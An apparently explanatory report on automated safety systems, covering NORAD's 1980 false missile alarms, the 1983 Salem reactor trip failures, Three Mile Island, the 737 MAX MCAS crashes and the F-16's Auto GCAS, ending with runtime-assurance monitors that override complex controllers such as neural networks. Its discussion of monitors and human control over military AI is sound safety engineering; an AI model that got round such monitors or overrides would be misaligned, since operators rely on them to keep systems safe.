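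NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Popular accounts blame a training tape that somebody loaded by mistake.

The fault of June 1980 arose downstream of the sensors. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending out.

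Having two kinds of sensor helped here because the command posts also had displays fed directly by some of the sensors. It does not help against such a fault if people see only the combined result. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the blank sensor displays had made duty officers suspect a false alarm from the start. However, data from the radars that watched for intercontinental missiles went only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on its analysis.

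Even with the evidence in front of them, officers took 32 minutes to end the conference of 3 June. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the sequence:

- At 2.25 a.m. SAC's screen showed two missiles, and eighteen seconds later 200. Within about two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- At 2.28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's screen cleared, but three minutes later it showed 2,020 missiles.
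- At 2.39 the Pentagon's duty officer called a first-level conference, and a minute later NORAD assessed the information as false.
- At 2.49 the duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off two minutes later.
- At 2.54 NORAD issued its formal "no", and at 2.57 the conference ended.

Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer raised the level to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. They conclude that the system as a whole worked, because people recognized that the data were false and prevented any irrevocable step. Podvig finds this too generous. He sees no good reason why the alarm did not end much earlier, and thinks officers followed the checklists despite what the sensors showed. Both readings fit the timeline. The separate sensor evidence kept the error from affecting a decision about nuclear weapons, but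 the procedures gave officers no quick way to act on that evidence.

NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault on the live system, and on 6 June it succeeded. SAC crews started their engines again, although the earlier alarm had been only three days before. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of its test message and added a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Until then, the officers had been instructed to react to any indication of attack.

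The remaining threat assessment conference followed a Soviet training exercise on 15 March 1980, in which submarines near the Kuril Islands fired four missiles. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the range of possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Infrared and radar sensors could both have confirmed the launch without revealing its purpose.

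### The price of waiting

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The National Security Archive gives warning times of 25 to 30 minutes for the satellites and about 15 for the northern radars. Waiting for the radars therefore takes 10 to 15 minutes, up to half the time available. Missiles from a submarine near the coast leave far less time, and an older American system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of them.

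In a real attack, confirmation could also fail to arrive. Hart and Goldwater point out that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early. Requiring two sensors to agree lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. If each sensor independently missed 5% of attacks, a rule requiring both to report an attack would miss almost 10%. When two kinds of sensor disagree, a person has to decide which to believe, because there is no majority as there can be in reactors, where several sensors vote.

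The United States reduced this problem by taking reversible steps first. SAC started its bombers' engines on ambiguous data because planes on the ground had only minutes to escape, and crews could switch the engines off again. Such steps can still be dangerous, since the other side may notice them. Reporters asked the Pentagon at the time whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and an official would not rule it out. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

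How long a country can wait also depends on its plans for retaliation. If its forces can survive a first strike, its leaders can wait until they are certain of an attack. The National Security Archive cites the analyst Bruce Blair, who argues that the United States weakened the safeguard of confirming an attack in the late 1970s, when it added the option of launching while under attack to its war plans. According to the Arms Control Association, the American and Russian presidents can both still retaliate before an attack is confirmed.

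The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are little evidence on this side of the problem, because all of them were false and a rule of ignoring every warning would have been right each time. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored. The political scientist Scott Sagan has raised the opposite worry, that officers would have been readier to believe the same false warnings during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension.

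### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the commitment in its written account of their meeting in Lima.

Two years later, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that it covers all military decisions that use AI. Bessent said that AI, which the administration calls "SI" for superintelligence, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

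This promise is less well documented than the narrower one of 2024. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China said more generally in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

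Human control of the final decision also doesn't determine what information the person has when making it. People were in control throughout June 1980, and Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He asks what would have happened if an AI system's assessment had replaced the random numbers on the screen. A call to NORAD might not have resolved the doubt if its staff did not know how the system had reached its answer. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, recommends that AI-enabled surveillance have several ways to check its results against actual events. For nuclear warning, officers would need access to the satellite and radar data separately from the AI's assessment.

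## Reactor shutdown systems and the failure at Salem, 1983

A nuclear reactor has something close to a safe state, which a missile battery lacks. Dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core stops the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a trip or a scram. The fuel keeps giving off heat and still needs cooling, but a needless trip mostly costs the owner some electricity sales. Equipment can therefore trip a reactor on far weaker evidence of danger than an officer would want before launching a missile.

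### Separate sensors and falling rods

A reactor's control system constantly makes small adjustments to keep power, temperature and water levels near their targets. The protection system does nothing until a measurement crosses a limit, and then it shuts the reactor down. If the two systems shared a water gauge that stuck at "normal", the control system might let the water run low without the protection system detecting it. Designers therefore try to give the protection system its own sensors, wiring and power supplies. They also divide it into several channels, each with its own sensor, so that one fire or severed cable cannot disable them all.

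The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires this separation in its design criteria. Under these criteria, quoted in the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), designers must limit the links between control and protection so that "safety is not significantly impaired" and use techniques such as diversity "to the extent practical".

In the last step of a shutdown, gravity pulls the control rods into the core. At Salem, a New Jersey plant with two pressurised water reactors, an electric current held the rods above the core. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the 1983 failures, the current ran through two circuit breakers in series. Opening either breaker cut the current and dropped the rods, as a power cut would have done. But the breakers were mechanical switches, and if the latches on both jammed, the current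 would keep flowing.

### Two votes out of four

Sensors fail too, so many protection systems have four channels measuring the same thing and trip the reactor when any two signal danger. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless disturbances, and the channels fail independently.

| Rule for tripping | Emergencies missed | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
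| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Both of two | about 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

A third channel lowers both error rates, which neither rule for two channels can do. A fourth cuts missed emergencies by a further factor of about 75, because three channels must fail before the system misses one. But it doubles the needless trips, because four channels form six pairs that could give a false alarm together, while three channels form only three. The fourth channel also lets technicians take one out for testing and still have a two-out-of-three vote.

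Needless trips cost money, and they also matter for safety because each one disturbs the plant and operates the shutdown equipment again. But voting improves only the decision to trip. At Salem, carrying out that decision still depended on two breakers of the same design.

### Two failures in three days

The NRC (1983) described the failure in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden. On the evening of 22 February, Salem's Unit 1 was at 20% power, starting up after refuelling, when it lost part of its electrical supply. The pump that fed water to the steam generators lost its control power, and the water level in one of them fell. The protection system correctly signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened.

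A supervisor had ordered a manual trip at about the same moment because of the other problems. Dircks (1983) recounts in *Salem Restart Status Report*, a paper for the NRC's commissioners, that the operator pulled the handle off its switch by mistake and had to put it back. The manual trip came 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal.

Nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. The plant's computer had printed a timed list of events, but the staff who reviewed it checked only their order, not the intervals between them. The signal came before the trip, as it should, and a manager approved a restart the next day.

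Just after midnight on 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, low water in a steam generator set off the trip signal again. Both breakers stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later, and took roughly half an hour to realise that the automatic system had failed. Staff discovered the 22 February failure only on the 26th, when they rechecked the printout after questions from the NRC. According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, no US commercial reactor had previously failed to trip automatically on a valid signal. The industry uses "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS) to mean a disturbance that designers expect in a plant's lifetime, followed by a failure of the trip system.

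The manual trip worked because it used a part that the automatic signal did not. Each breaker had an undervoltage device, which released a latch when its current stopped, and a shunt trip, which opened the breaker when it received current. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage device, while the manual switch operated both. On both days, the shunt trip opened the breakers. In principle, the undervoltage device was the better fail-safe because a loss of power would trigger it. The shunt trip needed power to work, and the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it.

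The operators also reached their decision independently of the automated system, which the Patriot crews of 2003 could not do. On 25 February the alarm panel showed that the protection system had generated a trip signal, but, according to Dircks, the operators "neither understood nor trusted the indications". Their distrust had some basis, because later tests showed that a signal shorter than ten milliseconds could light the alarm but be too short to trip the reactor. The operators instead concluded from the state of the plant that it needed shutting down, but this took most of the 25 seconds. The NRC called their response time reasonable, given their poor training.

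### Seven years without maintenance

The undervoltage devices had jammed because of friction in their latches. Dircks lists dirt, lack of lubrication, wear and corrosion among the likely contributors, with no single main cause. Both breakers had the same design, age and history of neglect, which made this a common-cause failure.

The plant had several chances to prevent the failure. Westinghouse, which made the breakers, had issued maintenance advice in 1974 after one failed at another plant. Salem's owner told the NRC that it had never known of this advice. The manuals it did have also recommended regular maintenance, but nobody did any between 1976, when the breakers were installed, and January 1983. That month, one breaker on Unit 2 failed to open on a real signal, but the other opened and tripped the reactor. The redundancy had worked as intended, and the failed breaker was a warning.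 In response, the plant serviced the breakers on Unit 1, but it recorded the job as unrelated to safety, so no quality check followed. The Westinghouse representative who supervised the work had not heard of the 1974 advice either.

Regular tests can miss an intermittent fault, and those at Salem did not reveal this one. The plant tested each undervoltage device every two months, and both breakers opened correctly on 20 February, two days before they failed. Too much testing can also wear a device out. The plant operated the breakers every week with the shunt trip, which may have done some harm, since the suspected causes of the failure included vibration from repeated operation. The NRC had the plant reduce this exercise to once a month.

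The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000, the largest up to that time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The agency allowed Salem to restart once the owner had promised a list of corrections. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, did not share his colleagues' confidence that they had found and resolved the underlying causes.

Both events were mild because the reactor was at low power. For a reactor like Salem's at full power, the worst expected case was a total loss of feedwater. NRC staff calculated that a manual trip within 30 seconds would prevent any appreciable heating, and a trip within about 75 seconds would prevent damage. After about 90 seconds, the pressure could pass 3,200 pounds per square inch, above which valves needed for emergency cooling might deform. The crew's response time of 25 seconds would have been quick enough. But if the control room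 switch had also failed, there would have been little time to spare, because the breakers were two floors below, about a minute away.

### The beta-factor model

The *Reactor Safety Study*, a federal risk assessment of the 1970s, had estimated that a reactor of this type would fail to trip about 3.6 times in 100,000 demands. Such estimates depend mostly on how often redundant parts fail together, and engineers commonly use the beta-factor model to work this out. It splits the failures of a channel into those that affect it alone and a share β (beta) that disables all channels at once. If each channel fails with probability Q, the probability that two fail together is:

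P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent (β = 0), both channels fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of failures are shared (β = 0.05), shared failures disable both channels once in 20,000 demands (0.05 × 0.001). Independent failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million, so the pair fails about 50 times as often as it would with no shared failures.

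Adding a third identical channel improves the result only from one in 19,600 to one in 20,000, because the shared failures disable it too. With two channels, reducing β from 5% to 1% improves the result to about one in 91,000. Once a system has two channels, spending money on making them different, or on having different people maintain them, therefore tends to achieve more than buying further copies. For small failure rates, β is nearly equal to the error correlation ρ between two equally reliable judges.

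The NRC analysis of Salem gives one breaker a failure probability of 0.0015, and the second a probability of 0.19 once the first has failed. Both therefore fail in about one demand in 3,500, whereas independent breakers would both fail in about one in 440,000. By these figures, the second breaker prevents only about four-fifths of the failures that one breaker alone would allow. The analysts also assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten. They put the chance of core damage, given both Salem failures, at 0.46%, or about one in 220. This may be too high, because their model did not fully account for the reactor's low power.

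The model's weakness is that β has to be estimated from experience, and joint failures are rare. An average over many plants also hides differences in maintenance. The NRC told Biden that counting Salem would roughly double its estimate of trip failures for reactors in general, but conceded that the true figure could vary widely between plants. At Salem in February 1983, β was close to one because both latches were sticking.

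### What the diversity rule requires

Regulators had worried about ATWS since the late 1960s. Reactor manufacturers objected that the remedies cost too much for such an unlikely event, and the two sides argued for more than a decade. An earlier NRC paper records that the staff had considered a second, diverse trip system but nobody had proposed a completely acceptable design. A new rule was about 95% complete when the Salem breakers failed.

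The rule came out in 1984 as section 50.62 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy, and it was still in force in August 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* sets different demands for different reactors:

- Every pressurised water reactor needs equipment, diverse from the trip system, that automatically starts the backup feedwater and stops the turbine.
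- Those built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, diverse system for cutting the power to the rods.
- Boiling water reactors need a diverse way of inserting the rods, a system that injects neutron-absorbing boron, and an automatic trip for the pumps that recirculate water through the core.

Salem's reactors are Westinghouse designs, so the rule did not require them to have a second trip system. Instead, it required equipment that limits the damage if the control rods fail to drop. The NRC calculations suggest why this might be enough. In a typical Westinghouse reactor that lost all feedwater and never tripped, the pressure would peak at about 3,650 pounds per square inch, or about 2,700 if the turbine stopped within 30 seconds.

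The required diversity begins at the sensor's output, so the backup may use the same sensors as the trip system. The backup therefore guards against faulty logic and stuck breakers, but not against a wrong reading from a shared sensor.

After the failures, engineers also rewired the automatic signal at Salem to operate the shunt trip as well as the undervoltage device. This cheap change would have prevented both failures. But both devices have to move the same mechanism, so a badly jammed breaker could still fail to open. When consultants measured six of Salem's breakers in March 1983, one needed 38 ounces of force to trip, above Westinghouse's limit of 31 for a new breaker. Other models had problems too. NRC minutes from June 1983 mention later trouble with two other types of breaker at the McGuire and San Onofre plants.

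### Three Mile Island, where people cut back a working safeguard

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, and the automatic trip shut the reactor down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

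About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. Within a few more minutes the operators had stopped one pump and throttled back the flow from another. A gauge showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill. But steam forming elsewhere in the system was keeping the tank full while the core lost water. About half the core melted. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

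The crews at Three Mile Island and Salem both trusted their own reading of the plant over an automatic system. The outcomes differed partly because the gauge at Three Mile Island was misleading, and partly because of what the controls let each crew do. Salem's operators used theirs to trip the reactor, and would have lost some electricity if they had been wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island could switch off a safeguard, and their mistake destroyed the reactor. It makes sense to let anyone start a safeguard at once but to set strict conditions for stopping it. Within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC told plants that operators should not override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would itself be unsafe.

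### Whether extra safeguards make a plant safer

Unlike the commission, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the operators could not have understood the accident as it happened, because several small failures had interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. Additional safety devices may make this problem worse, since each adds new parts and connections. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added late as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

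Scott Sagan extended the argument to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites. He agreed that an added safeguard can cause an accident. He also thought that guards who know others are on duty may take less care, and that managers who feel safer may take more risks.

Reactor engineers reply that the complexity depends partly on design. A backup that can only cut the current to the rods has few ways to do harm, and the rules on separation limit how far a fault in one system can spread to another. The beta-factor model also gives a threshold for Sagan's effect. For the two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands and share 5% of their failures, complacency would have to make each fail about 16 times as often, or once in 64 demands, before the pair became no better than one well-maintained channel.

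But that calculation holds β fixed, and neglect can also raise β. The same missed maintenance disabled both breakers at Salem. The staff do not seem to have neglected one breaker because they were counting on the other; they did not know what maintenance the breakers needed. So Salem is better evidence that backups can fail from a shared cause than that they make people careless. It also counts somewhat against Perrow's argument, because the shunt trip was an additional device and it prevented something worse.

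### Shared faults in digital protection systems

Perrow's worry about hidden connections applies more strongly to digital protection systems, because redundant channels often run identical copies of a program and so share its faults. According to NRC guidance, engineers can fully test only fairly simple digital systems, and digital upgrades can link functions that used to have separate equipment.

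Under the NRC's 1993 policy, as quoted in a later NRC staff paper, a diverse means "shall be required" if a shared fault could disable a safety function. In 2022 the staff asked for more flexibility, and the commissioners agreed in May 2023, with some changes. Under the guidance of May 2024, an applicant must still look for shared faults in the digital system, but can deal with each one by preventing it, limiting its effects, or showing that it adds little to the plant's risk. A diverse backup is compulsory only if the fault matters to risk and no other measure is good enough. The backup may be an operator if there is time to act. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable, unless the applicant can show that another arrangement is as safe.

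This saves money on backups that would hardly ever matter. But it relies on estimates of risk, and the NRC itself says that traditional methods of design analysis cannot predict how likely these faults are. It also warns that nobody has benchmarked one published method for scoring a system's diversity. The old estimate for trip failures had the same weakness, even though it concerned breakers, which are far simpler than software.

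In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen its requirements further, as part of a wholesale revision ordered by President Trump. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let applicants depart from the general design criteria, including those on diversity and on separating protection from control, without a formal exemption. Applicants would still have to justify each departure, and operating reactors would keep their existing terms, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

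## Two automatic systems that take the controls from a pilot

Software that moves an aircraft's controls needs better evidence before it acts than a reactor trip does, because a needless movement can itself cause a crash. One such system, on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Another, on the F-16 fighter jet, has saved at least 13 pilots.

### One bad sensor on the 737 MAX

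The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when it is already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Boeing countered this upward push partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

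NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report from the US accident investigation board, describes the original version of MCAS. The system operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

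This repetition made a false reading dangerous. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. Several commands could tilt it so far that the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column, which moves a separate surface called the elevator.

Three crews are known to have faced the fault.

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | What the crew did | Outcome |
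|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° higher | Countered several movements, then cut off the electric trim | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° higher | Countered two movements, cut off the electric trim, then apparently restored it | Crashed, 157 dead |

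The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement, miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The standard installation test would have revealed the error, but Indonesian investigators could not establish that mechanics had done the test properly. On the first of the two flights, the crew handled the failure well enough to hide how serious it was, as had happened at Salem. The captain told an engineer afterward that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed, but *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the investigation, calls the crew's defect entry incomplete. Nobody fixed the fault before the next flight.

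### Pilots as the assumed fail-safe

Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser by mistake as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, because it expected the pilots to correct the movement. It assumed that they would readily recognise the problem and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. If the movements continued, it expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which was to cut off the electric trim and trim by hand.

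Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that a pilot would take "immediate action". None of the assumptions the NTSB lists gives a figure in seconds. In practice, the MCAS cycle set the deadline. MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds and could start again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. But the tests left out the faulty sensor, which in a real aircraft also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. On all three flights, the stick shaker started around take-off, before MCAS activated.

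The pilots were therefore not an independent check. The fault that triggered MCAS also gave them several other problems to diagnose at once, which made them less likely to recognise what MCAS was doing. The NTSB compares this with the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew find the cause, a blockage in the speed sensors. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed could have helped the 737 crews. Boeing had meant it to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

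The Lion Air crews also had to work out what was happening without knowing about MCAS, which the investigation summary calls "undisclosed". Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian crew did cut MCAS off after its second movement. But the same switches disabled the pilots' own electric trim, which was the easiest way to correct what MCAS had done. The aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief trim corrections about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that they had switched the trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

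NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said there was a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what these crews experienced. Even the crew that landed did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to give a rate, but with one success in three, a designer cannot take the right response for granted. One could still put more of the blame on people, since the crew that landed showed that the fault was survivable. Indonesia's final report listed 89 findings and no single cause, and the contributing factors included poor pilot reporting and training (Bellamy, 2019).

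### A function the aircraft can do without

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and published its review of the redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. After it acts once at a high angle of attack, it cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value. Boeing's *737 Updates* adds that MCAS never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone.

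A disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong, but the aircraft can respond safely without that information. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that a disagreement switches off both MCAS and the speed trim system it belongs to, and that neither is needed to fly the plane. This response would not suit a system that was the aircraft's only means of control.

Comparing the two sensors does not help if both read too high by a similar amount, for instance because of the same calibration error. The FAA therefore required airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service, and the repair manual now includes a final independent check. If a false reading still gets through, the other two changes limit its effect to one push that the pilots can counteract.

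The review also found another, extremely remote fault in the flight control computers that would have required a quick response from the crew. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops wrong stabiliser commands. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Pilots can still override MCAS, but the design no longer relies on them doing so quickly.

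### The F-16's last-moment pull-up

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft ordered the student three times to recover, and a recorded warning to pull up played in the cockpit. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

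Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the system's developers. Earlier systems gave only a warning, which is no use to a pilot who is unconscious and not much use to one who is disoriented. Auto GCAS works in four steps:

1. It predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now.
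2. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path would meet the buffered terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
4. It returns control as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

The computer predicts the path the jet would take in a recovery, rather than its current course, so the jet can dive steeply towards a mountain without triggering the system. It acts only when recovery is about to become impossible.

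The engineers chose this late moment to avoid needless interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The engineers measured the time left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds, in which a jet at 400 knots covers about 300 metres. With less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an intervention by Auto GCAS does not count as a nuisance. Waiting also gives the system evidence about the pilot, because one who has still not pulled up is probably unable to.

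The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to an open-source version, explains that a system that keeps interrupting normal flight will distract pilots, and they will turn it off. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off.

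The first requirement means that Auto GCAS disables itself when it detects a fault in the equipment it relies on. Otherwise, a failed navigation unit might cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down when there is doubt, but an F-16 usually has a competent pilot, so doing nothing is the better default. However, a pilot who passes out while the system is disabled has no protection, and some dives will be beyond recovery even when it is working. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions.

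Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, start one themselves, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off. The off switch is less of a weakness than Three Mile Island might suggest, because the system mainly protects pilots who cannot act, and a pilot alert enough to override it can usually fly the jet. The exception is a disoriented pilot, who may be awake but convinced that the recovery is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system, so removing it might have reduced its use.

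The latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved since the system entered service in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes the count to Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system too. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was about to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler. The count comes from the manufacturer, though there is little doubt about a case such as the one in Arizona. It covers only successes, so we can't calculate the miss rate or the false alarm rate in service from it.

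| | MCAS as first delivered | Auto GCAS on the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | One angle-of-attack sensor | Predicted recovery path compared with a terrain map |
| Response to a faulty input | Acted on it, with no comparison | Disables itself if it detects the fault |
| Extent of the action | A fixed step, repeated while the reading stayed high | One standard manoeuvre, which ends when the jet is clear |
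| If the pilot does nothing | A false reading can crash the aircraft | The aircraft recovers from a real dive |

### Runtime assurance and the switching rule

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller when a safety limit is near. The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. In it, a complex controller does the normal work while a monitor tracks the system's state and the controller's commands. A switching rule determines when to intervene, and a backup controller then brings the system to safety. On the F-16, the pilot is the complex controller and the standard pull-up is the backup.

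Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers do not have to prove the complex controller safe. In commercial aviation, they must show that a failure with unacceptable consequences is "extremely improbable", or about one failure in a billion flight hours, and they can rarely show this for a large neural network. With runtime assurance, the proof needs to cover only the monitor, the switch and the backup. It stays valid when someone updates the complex controller, because the monitor checks only what the commands would do to the system.

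Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the switching rule with a car approaching a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe, because it cannot stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still prevent a collision. With full braking as the backup, the car is safe as long as:

v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the car's speed, a is the deceleration its brakes can achieve, and d is the distance to the wall. The left side is the braking distance. Before passing on a command, the monitor calculates the speed and distance the car would have after one more step. If the car could still stop from there, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise the backup brakes at once.

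Suppose a car is 30 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, but a faulty controller keeps commanding a mild acceleration of 2 metres per second every second. The monitor checks every tenth of a second.

| Time | Speed | Distance to wall | Braking distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20.0 m/s | 30.00 m | 25.00 m | |
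| After 0.1 s | 20.2 m/s | 27.99 m | 25.50 m | Allow this step |
| After 0.2 s | 20.4 m/s | 25.96 m | 26.01 m | Refuse this step and brake |

The monitor allows the first step because the car could still stop afterwards. It blocks the second, regardless of why the controller was accelerating, so the car starts braking at 27.99 metres and stops about 2.5 metres from the wall.

This simple rule always brakes at full force, which can be rough on passengers and machinery, and the system may switch rapidly back and forth near the limit. A more elaborate method, active set invariance filtering, finds the permitted command closest to the one the controller issued. In the car, it might reduce the acceleration and then brake gradually, which is smoother but needs more computation.

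For a car approaching a wall, engineers can calculate the whole set of safe states in advance. That calculation is too difficult for more complicated systems, so Auto GCAS simulates the backup manoeuvre during the flight. The simulation has to be accurate, and it becomes more sensitive to errors the further ahead it runs.

### What the guarantee depends on

In the mathematical model, the guarantee holds for any complex controller, however bad. In a real system it depends on several conditions.

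The sensors have to be accurate. If the car's sensor overstates the distance by five metres, the monitor allows two more steps before it brakes, and the car hits the wall at about 23 km/h. The monitor can add a buffer for such errors, but a larger buffer causes more needless braking. It can also check whether readings are plausible or have stopped arriving. MCAS was not a Simplex system, but it also failed to meet this condition, because it had no way to detect that its one reading was false.

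The model of the vehicle also has to be accurate, or at least err on the side of caution. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 5 metres per second squared, the same car would need almost 41 metres to stop but would have 28. It would hit the wall at about 41 km/h, even though the monitor had followed its rule correctly. Engineers can guard against this by basing the calculation on the worst braking they expect, but the monitor will then intervene earlier on dry roads.

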